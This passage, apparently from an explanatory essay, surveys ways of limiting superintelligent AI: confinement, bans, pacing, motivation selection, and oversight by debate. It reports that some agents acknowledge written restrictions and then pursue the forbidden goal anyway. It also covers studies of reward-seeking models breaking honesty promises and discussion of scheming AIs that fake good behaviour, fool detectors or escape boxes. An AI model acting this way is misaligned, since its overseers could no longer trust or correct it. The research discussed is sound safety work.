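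Luuk's second premise, which is hard to dispute, assumes that an AI that can neither act nor communicate has a negligible effect on the world, however intelligent it is. This must apply to benefits as well as harms. But even a very narrow channel can be valuable. With twenty yes-or-no answers, an AI could identify which of about a million compounds a chemist should test. The damage a channel allows depends more on what people do with the answers than on how many answers the AI can give. A single false "yes" about the safety of a drug could kill people while the AI stayed in its box.

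Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the confinement has to last. Suppose a box has a constant 1% chance of failing each month. The chance that it fails is 11% within one year and 70% within ten. This box would be too unreliable to use permanently, but it might be good enough for three months of testing. The monthly chance would fall if engineers kept repairing weaknesses, and rise if the AI kept learning. For a superintelligence it might be close to 100% in the first month, in which case even temporary confinement would be useless.

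Carlsmith thinks that stopping a superintelligence would require superhuman help, but that this help might come from a combination of weaker or more specialised AIs, perhaps with people playing a part. This is a weaker claim than the one people sometimes make, that only another superintelligent agent could do it. He calls it "an extremely dicey game" to depend on helpers that might secretly side with the AI they are guarding.

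Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use the term "AI enforcement" for using AIs to prevent other AIs from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum expect more intelligent enforcers to be more effective, but don't require them to be superintelligent. The enforcers must, however, have the goal of stopping other AIs. If the first AI to gain an advantage can keep it, its makers must design it as an enforcer from the start. Using one AI to confine another therefore still requires shaping an AI's goals.

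Carlsmith points out that the definition of superintelligence rules out some limits. This applies to limits on skills such as persuasion, but not limits on access. A superintelligence could still lack a password, an internet connection or permission to spend money. Carlsmith adds that people will not have solved the full problem unless they leave it enough freedom to provide its main benefits.

The argument gives good reason to distrust any plan that depends on confining a superintelligence indefinitely, and Carlsmith distrusts such plans too. Confinement still has some value, because even an imperfect box makes an escape attempt less attractive and might hold the weaker AIs that people use first.

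### Intelligence, knowledge and means of action

Someone who proposes to limit an AI may want to limit its intelligence, its knowledge, its means of action, or the speed at which developers build more capable successors. Luuk's paper, published in November 2026, recommends concentrating on knowledge and means of action. It represents an AI's effect on the world by a formula:

impact = IKC + KC + C

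Here I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the AI is able and permitted to take. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the AI achieves by discovering things, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it can achieve through authority alone, as an incompetent dictator can.

An AI with maximum intelligence (1), moderate knowledge (0.5) and little control (0.1) has an impact of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.2. Halving its intelligence reduces this to 0.175, halving its knowledge reduces it to 0.15, and halving its control reduces it to 0.1. Since control appears in every term, halving it always halves the total.

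Luuk's preference for limiting control is thus built into the formula, which Luuk offers as a minimal sketch, not an empirical result. The formula also doesn't settle the main dispute, whether a very intelligent AI could increase its own control.

Luuk argues that a superintelligence usually couldn't gain new knowledge of the physical world quickly, because that requires experiments. Archimedes was perhaps as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. A superintelligence would generate better hypotheses, but it would still have to wait for experimental results.

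To estimate the effect, Luuk simulated agents searching for discoveries. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis to test. Otherwise it picks at random from all the hypotheses, a fraction r of which are productive. Its chance of a productive test is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19%. The superintelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches a ceiling of 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

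In the simulations, slow experiments held back even a perfect agent, which needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. Luuk also added ten "chokepoints", steps that require slow authorisation. In the digital setting, these cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the superintelligent agent wasted less time on bad ideas and so spent a larger share of its time waiting for permission.

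These results show what chokepoints do if they hold. In the simulation, a chokepoint is only a delay, and no agent can get around it. The agents also choose from a given pool of hypotheses, so none can think of a strategy outside it. This leaves out the superhuman strategies that worry Carlsmith. The ceiling on the advantage is also somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the intelligence assigned to the weaker agent. The ceiling is 1,000 against the least intelligent agent in the study.

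Luuk's practical advice is still sensible. Luuk recommends giving AIs no more access than they need, dividing duties among several people, and requiring physical keys or approval through an independent channel for critical actions. With these measures, an AI that manipulated one employee would still lack the authority to do anything decisive. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest for tasks done entirely on computers, such as financial transfers, and that companies have a commercial incentive to remove approval steps that slow them down.

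Luuk argues against relying on limits to an AI's intelligence. If an AI improves very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, the other limits will also have time to work. A less intelligent AI is also less useful, and Luuk cites Bostrom's point that a severely stunted AI leaves the breakthrough to somebody else's AI.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless favours something close to a limit on intelligence. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare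 between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the limit. For example, developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would presumably predict ordinary text badly. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than nothing.

### Before and after rapid improvement

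Barrett and Baum distinguish limits by when they take effect relative to a "takeoff", in which the repeated self-improvement that I. J. Good described produces a superintelligence. Some limits prevent or halt a takeoff. Others contain the resulting superintelligence, by confinement or AI enforcement.

They present this as a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that together lead to a catastrophe. They first say that containment fails if either kind of limit fails, and then that a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage if it takes off and nobody contains it. Only the second version makes sense, because a superintelligence that never comes into existence doesn't need to be contained. If each kind of limit had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of a dominant superintelligence would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

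The two chances are probably not independent, since a fast takeoff would also leave less time to prepare a box. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one slow enough that they can. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a soft takeoff but not with a hard one. They also mention a suggestion that an earlier start would make a soft takeoff more likely, because hardware and software would be less advanced, but designers would then have less time to make the AI safe.

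### Prohibition

Governments could try to prevent a takeoff by banning superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that some 68,000 people had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* in late 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In September 2026, legislators in the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

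A successful ban on superintelligence would work however capable such a system might be, because there would be no system to resist it. Its success would depend on whether governments could find and stop the people who would build one. Chesterman, a legal scholar, doubts that prohibition alone would be enough, since it could drive the work underground or abroad, and states don't want to miss out on the benefits of AI. But he notes that countries have imposed such prohibitions before, on human cloning and on chemical and biological weapons.

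Chesterman also doubts that a law could easily define which machines to forbid. The *Statement* refers to superintelligence, but an inspector who waited until a system met that description would act too late. The legal limit would have to apply to something inspectors can measure earlier, such as the amount of computing used in training, and be low enough to allow for systems that turn out more capable than expected. It would also need regular revision, because the same amount of computing produces more capable systems as algorithms improve.

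Barrett and Baum discuss a milder measure, in which review boards would assess the risk of each research project and stop or redirect the dangerous ones. The boards would have to judge those risks correctly, and they could miss projects that are secret or in other countries.

### Slowing development down

Companies can also slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up.

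In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

The sequel also announced delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This wait is meant to slow the development of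 the model's successors by restricting what people may use it for.

Amodei proposed a similar waiting period, required by law and initially lasting 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of all three measures (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of a stricter measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing that companies devote to making AI more capable.

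| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
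| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new AI model, although researchers can still use the previous one, which is only a little worse.

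These figures are medians or rough estimates, and they are very uncertain. They also come from one group's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the same group, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.

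Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei's offer to a driver who needs to stop in thick fog near the Grand Canyon but only slows from 90 km/h to 85.

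Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040.

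Gould and Bostock disagree with Larsen and Dean mainly about how much time safety work needs. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing would provide a year. Larsen and Dean expect a year to be too little to prevent a takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

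## Shaping what an AI wants

If somebody eventually built a superintelligence and gave it room to act, people's safety would depend on its motives, which delays and bans do not determine. This is why Bostrom thought motivation selection would be necessary in the long run.

### Bostrom's four methods

Direct specification means writing out the AI's rules or goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) discusses the standard example, Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. People come to harm all the time, so a superintelligent robot with a decisive advantage might put everyone into an artificial coma to prevent it. Its programmers could redefine "harm" to include comas, but like the drafters of any law, they couldn't foresee every case. Danaher adds that every known moral rule has counterexamples.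 For example, a rule to do the most good might require killing one patient and using the organs to save five. Most people recoil from this because of intuitions that an AI might not share.

The coma example works only if the robot is very capable. A robot that interpreted the law just as literally but could only vacuum floors would be a nuisance at worst.

Domesticity means giving the AI a desire to act only on a small scale and in a narrow setting. An example is an Oracle that wants only to answer questions correctly and is content to stay in its box. Even this goal could lead it to acquire enormous resources, because more computing power would make it surer of its answers. A modest target may not help either. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) recounts Bostrom's case of an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them,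 then exhausts the universe's resources checking its count. Domesticity works only if the AI's idea of a small effect matches its designers'.

With indirect normativity, designers give the AI a procedure for working out its values instead of the values themselves. For example, they might tell it to achieve whatever people would have wished it to if they had thought about the matter long and hard. A slightly wrong procedure could have devastating results, especially if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage and nobody can correct it. Davis objects that even if the procedure worked, a superintelligence looking for the ultimate moral truth might decide that people are vermin, as the king of Brobdingnag does in *Gulliver's Travels*, and replace them with something worthier. He thinks people would be entitled to resist that decision, however wise it was.

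Augmentation starts with a system whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human brain, and makes it more intelligent. Danaher points out that this might be wonderful with Florence Nightingale but nightmarish with Hitler. The process could exaggerate flaws that were harmless in an ordinary person. It could also corrupt a good person, who might conclude that human extinction would be best. A company that builds its AI from scratch can't use augmentation.

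### Understanding morality and following it

Greater ability could make these methods either safer or more dangerous. A more intelligent AI is better at working out what people mean by "harm" or "a small effect", so it is less likely to misread its instructions. But if it has the wrong goal, it will also be better at pursuing and hiding that goal.

Davis considers the benefit decisive. He thinks that understanding ethics as people do is one of the easier problems in AI, and that the superintelligence in Bostrom's book would have to solve it anyway, because it is supposed to be a master manipulator and an AI that didn't understand what people consider moral would manipulate them badly. Once an AI understands this, Davis finds it hard to see any technical difficulty in getting it to comply.

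Davis suggests choosing a set of admirable people, all of them dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. The AI, having read their biographies, would be instructed, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis intends this as a minimal standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a contribution to moral philosophy or a guide to everyday decisions. He concedes that it is useless until an AI has very powerful understanding, but says the same of all Bostrom's solutions.

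The standard depends on whom the developers choose. Davis says he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that considered the question for itself. But many admired people in 1700 accepted slavery, one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

A more basic problem is that an AI could understand morality perfectly without caring about it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), recalls the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". Con artists, for example, know what their victims consider honest and deceive them anyway. Davis's point about manipulation actually supports this objection, since it implies that an AI with bad goals has a reason to study morality.

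Davis's confidence makes more sense for an ordinary program, which executes whatever its programmers write. Developers shape today's AIs largely by training them, and an AI that earns high scores for moral behaviour may have learned to value morality or to please whoever awards the scores. Davis's instruction would restrain an AI that already wanted to follow instructions, but it doesn't provide a way to produce one.

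Understanding may still help produce the right motives if it comes early enough. Carlsmith contrasts AI training with evolution, which could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers start to shape their behaviour. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to become part of what the AI wants. He also takes some comfort from how well fairly simple training has worked so far, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. These are reasonable grounds for optimism about AIs similar to current ones, but they are weaker for an AI with options no current model has had.

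### The leap to dangerous situations

Carlsmith addresses that problem in an August 2025 essay. He calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a rogue option that could really succeed and would be catastrophic. Developers can safely train and test the AI only on other inputs, because a bad result on a dangerous one could mean losing control for good. But the AI must behave well the first time it receives a dangerous input. Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes".

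Carlsmith's approach assumes that the AI can defeat the safeguards around it in at least some of the situations where people will use it. A program that only recommends films has no dangerous inputs, so its developers can test it in exactly the conditions it will face. As an AI's abilities grow, more inputs become dangerous unless security improves at the same rate, and fewer remain for testing. Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous in any substantial conversation with a human, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most existing computer security. At the extreme, no safe tests would remain. His approach therefore still needs limits on what the AI can do, at least while developers study it.

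People sometimes get things right without a test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. An AI also doesn't have to behave well on every conceivable dangerous input, only on those it receives. If the first leap succeeds, developers gain some evidence that their methods work and can use the AI's labour to prepare for the next. But they can't make mistakes on any later leap to a new kind of dangerous input either.

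### Carlsmith's four steps

Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. He doesn't regard them as a solution, and isn't sure they count as a plan.

1. Make the AI follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Make sure the behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

To train an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, developers have to recognise a good result. If they reward an AI for lies they can't detect, they may be teaching it to lie. Judging work that exceeds human understanding probably requires help from other AIs, and Carlsmith worries that people could quickly lose the ability to judge it without noticing. Even if the judgements are accurate, fixing bad behaviour on some inputs might keep causing it on others. This step doesn't have to work perfectly,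 however, because an AI that has learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world.

Making sure that an AI isn't faking good behaviour leaves much less room for error, and Carlsmith considers it the hardest step. The main worry is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in order to gain power later. This assumes that the AI understands its situation and can plan beyond the current task. It must also be able to tell a test from a real opportunity, or be cautious enough to behave well whenever it isn't sure. As an AI gets better at all this, its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that it isn't scheming.

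Developers could try to fool the AI with a fake chance to go rogue, such as an apparently unguarded way out of its computer. If this always worked, developers could largely learn how it would behave on dangerous inputs without exposing it to any. But a smarter AI could probably spot the trick, and some opportunities are very hard to fake, such as those that would come from great technological progress. Carlsmith thinks it might be easier to change the AI's beliefs directly than to build a convincing false world around it, but he wouldn't count on either.

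Detecting that an AI is scheming also doesn't stop it from scheming. If developers train the AI until their detector finds nothing, they may only teach it to fool the detector. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely if developers use the detector only to check the finished AI, not to train it. Repeated checking can still select for AIs that hide well, though more slowly.

An honest AI could still change when it gained real power. Carlsmith illustrates the third step with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Suppose an AI never meets a Dolphins fan in training but can press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button and want to be sure it still won't when it meets a Dolphins fan. They could leave fans of the Jets and Patriots out of training too, test how the AI behaves with them, and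 expect much the same with Dolphins fans. This works because fans of different teams are much alike, whereas the first real chance to seize power may not closely resemble anything the developers could study safely.

The leap would be even harder to predict if the AI's abilities improved at the same time. Carlsmith compares giving a kind and honest person the chance to kill you and take your money with giving them the same chance after they take an untested intelligence-enhancing drug. He therefore recommends that developers improve an AI's abilities while it has only safe inputs, then test it again before it gets any dangerous ones. Each generation of AIs then has less to get right, because an AI that refuses to escape and improve itself doesn't need motives that would survive becoming vastly more intelligent. If it is trustworthy, it can also help people prepare the next generation. Developers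 can follow this recommendation only if safe inputs still exist at the new level of ability.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about finding suitable instructions, because sabotage, escape and attacks on people plainly violate most reasonable orders, and developers could use obedient AIs to search for loopholes. This resembles direct specification, but programmers can rely on the AI's understanding for much of what they would otherwise have had to specify in advance. The AI would know that nobody who asked it to prevent harm wanted people put in a coma, and it would act on that knowledge if the other three steps had succeeded.

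For all these steps, researchers can study AIs far more thoroughly than people. They can run the same AI through a huge range of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training alters the results. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to create an AI of roughly human ability that one would trust more than a human to turn down world domination. But he also says the standard that counts is whether the AI is actually safe, and few people would want to trust a human that far.

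### Reward-seeking in current models

In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually automated) scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, saying that the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. Stating the preferences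 in a prompt would be less reliable, because models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose what they think the testers want to see.

The documents have to set two parties against each other. In earlier trials that used only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues tested the improved method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

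They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against the other parties as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, its preferences changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

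| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it thought the opposite. In the second case it broke 87% of its promises, which was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, which would explain why the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set. That doesn't explain why the difference between the two sets' effects grew so much from the early version to the late one.

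Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

These results don't show that o3 was scheming. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its motives, but their method can't identify which kind a model is. Only the second kind is a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, but the first is also a problem for his plan. It could follow instructions perfectly on every safe input without deceit, then lose its reason to do so when no grader was present or when it could take control of the grader. Training on more varied tasks may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants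 will score as well as one that shares the developers' aims.

The experiments provide little evidence about what a superintelligence would want. The o3 versions were far less capable and had no safety training, and most of the tests involved programming. The measurement also relies on the model accepting false beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that the models in their study doubted these beliefs, but a superintelligence might well notice that its beliefs about its grader conflicted with what else it knew. Their method is an early version of Carlsmith's idea of changing an AI's beliefs directly, so it also matters for his second step how long the method keeps working as models improve.

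### Which traits training favours

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with further training because it scores well on many kinds of task. To measure such trends, van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This is a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

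An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of training by a fixed factor makes up for it. If real training works this way, developers face a tradeoff, because varied training is the usual remedy for narrow bad habits but could also help reward-seeking dominate.

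Biologists similarly predict how a gene will spread based on how common it is and how much it helps its carriers. Suppose a model shows some bad habit in one in a thousand answers, and each round of training raises the odds of the habit by 10%. The habit would appear in about 1% of answers after 24 rounds, 9% after 48 and 49% after 72. Developers who tested the model only during the first third of training might dismiss the habit as negligible.

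The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives evidence that such predictions can work on real models. Its developers measured how common various behaviours were before reinforcement learning and how much the reward function favoured each one. These two facts together predicted later changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone. For the reward itself they used a simple equation:

dR/dt = κησ

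Here R is the average reward, σ is how much the reward varies within a group of attempts, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. Reward therefore rises quickly while some attempts do much better than others, and levels off once they all do about equally well. The developers estimated the constant from a single run, and the equation's predictions across 318 runs correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

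With forecasts like these, developers could correct a reward function before it made a bad trait common, which would help with Carlsmith's first step. The same mathematics might apply to training a much more capable AI. But developers would still have to observe a trait to measure how common it is and whether the reward favours it. An AI's willingness to seize power when it is sure to succeed might never show in training on safe inputs, in which case they would have no starting figure for the equation.

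## Overseeing a more capable AI

Oversight means inspecting an AI's behaviour or reasoning in order to block or correct it. It can limit an AI, when the overseer's verdict blocks an action, or shape its motives, when the verdict is used as a training signal. A mistake usually does more harm in training. If a reviewer misses a security flaw when deciding whether to install an AI's code, one flawed program is installed. If the same verdict is used as a reward, the AI also becomes more likely to write programs with similar flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while wrongly approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

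### Overseeing without approving everything

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the people responsible for stopping an AI need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. A manager who approves a plan without being able to evaluate it lacks the first. An operator could meet all three conditions and oversee an AI without approving every decision, by giving it narrow permissions, monitoring it automatically and rehearsing what to do if something goes wrong.

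*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need, including authority to intervene, relevant skills, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. Even with all of these, oversight may not happen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because a company may skip checks to save time or money.

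### Controllability and alignment

An overseer's objection is useless if the AI carries on regardless. In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define controllability as an AI's ability to yield reliably to explicit signals to stop, change course or accept a restriction, and to work normally otherwise. Alignment concerns what an AI tends to do by default, while controllability concerns whether authorised people can still change its course when that default is wrong. A well-meaning AI could ignore a stop order because it is sure it knows better, and an AI with bad goals could stop because an outside mechanism forces it to.

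Li and colleagues want control signals to outrank the task, take effect in time, bind the AI while it is running, stay in force over long tasks, and leave a record that people can inspect. They built ControlBench, a set of 900 risky tasks that each come with a restriction, to find out how far current agents fall short. An agent fails if it makes material progress towards what the restriction forbids. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its model. It failed 63% of the time without safety add-ons, and 58% and 59% with two kinds of add-on. Agents often acknowledged the restriction, added cautious language, and continued towards the forbidden goal.

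These failure rates are far higher than the few per cent that Biyani and colleagues found with stop orders, but the tests are very different. Li and colleagues generated their tasks with techniques designed to draw models into misbehaviour, and they put each restriction in the text of the task. ControlBench therefore measures how often an agent disregards a written rule, not how often it would overcome a mechanism that cut off its access. The benefit of the add-ons is also uncertain, because the agent without them had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and five retries.

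Li and colleagues do not regard controllability as a substitute for alignment. They concede that controllability has drawbacks, such as needless interruptions and disputes about who should have the authority to intervene. They have outlined an architecture for controllable agents but not built it.

### Checking and doing

People can oversee a more capable AI only if checking its work stays easier than doing it, or if the overseers become more capable as the AI does. Checking is sometimes much easier. For example, a simple program can verify every step of a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. But checking whether an economic policy will work over twenty years may be about as hard as designing the policy.

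Carlsmith points out that overseers only have to recognise bad behaviour while it is happening, whereas people who try to secure a system in advance have to anticipate every form it could take. Overseers lose this advantage if a superintelligence uses strategies that people can't recognise even while they are under way.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political institutions rest on a similar assumption. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank whose staff know more about money than it does, because it can still monitor the bank's performance and take the power back. If a superintelligence held such a position, it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. Rost also expects normally independent safeguards to start failing together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. For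 example, an auditor, a court and a regulator provide little more protection than one of them alone if none can evaluate the AI's explanation of what it did.

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Overseers might therefore still be able to check the work of more capable models if they can use the better critics safely.

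### Debate and other forms of assisted review

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers, human or machine, supervise a more capable AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the main ones. In iterated amplification, developers build a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. In weak-to-strong supervision, they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't have found an error alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

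Debate seems to help people somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They designed the experiment so that about half the judges would start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges picked the true claim out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy produced no improvement. Guessing would have scored 50%. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

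The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. These results matter because a company checking millions of outputs would have to use AI judges for most of them.

Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising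 them. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking after seeing the criticism.

A weak judge can benefit from a critic's ability, but it still has to be able to check specific claims. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and a computer could verify the answers to all the problems, whereas overseers need help most where no such test exists. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so this kind of review would take much less work than a full debate.

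The models may not need to be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when two models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when the models debated. Collaboration probably depends more on the models' good faith than debate does, because neither model has a reason to expose a falsehood they share.

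Developers can also use debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In another study they cite, training with a weaker judge improved models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Trusted and untrusted overseers

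A capable overseer is no use if it sides with the AI it is supposed to check. Carlsmith calls an overseer trusted if developers can assume that it isn't scheming to undermine their safety efforts. His main examples are people and fairly weak AIs such as GPT-4. Another copy of the AI under review is untrusted. Developers may not have an overseer that is both trustworthy and capable enough to judge a superintelligence's work.

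Developers can test an untrusted overseer by giving it examples of bad behaviour they created and seeing whether it reports them. AI control researchers also design safeguards meant to prevent harm even if a model is deliberately trying to cause it. Carlsmith thinks such methods could be useful with weaker AIs, but he wouldn't rely on them for superintelligences.

He is more hopeful about starting with trusted overseers and building up. People and weak AIs would oversee a somewhat stronger AI, and if they made it trustworthy, it would help oversee the next. The overseers would then become more capable along with the AIs they oversee. Even a slow and expensive superhuman overseer would be valuable if developers could trust it, because they could save it for the most important decisions.

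### Measuring oversight with games

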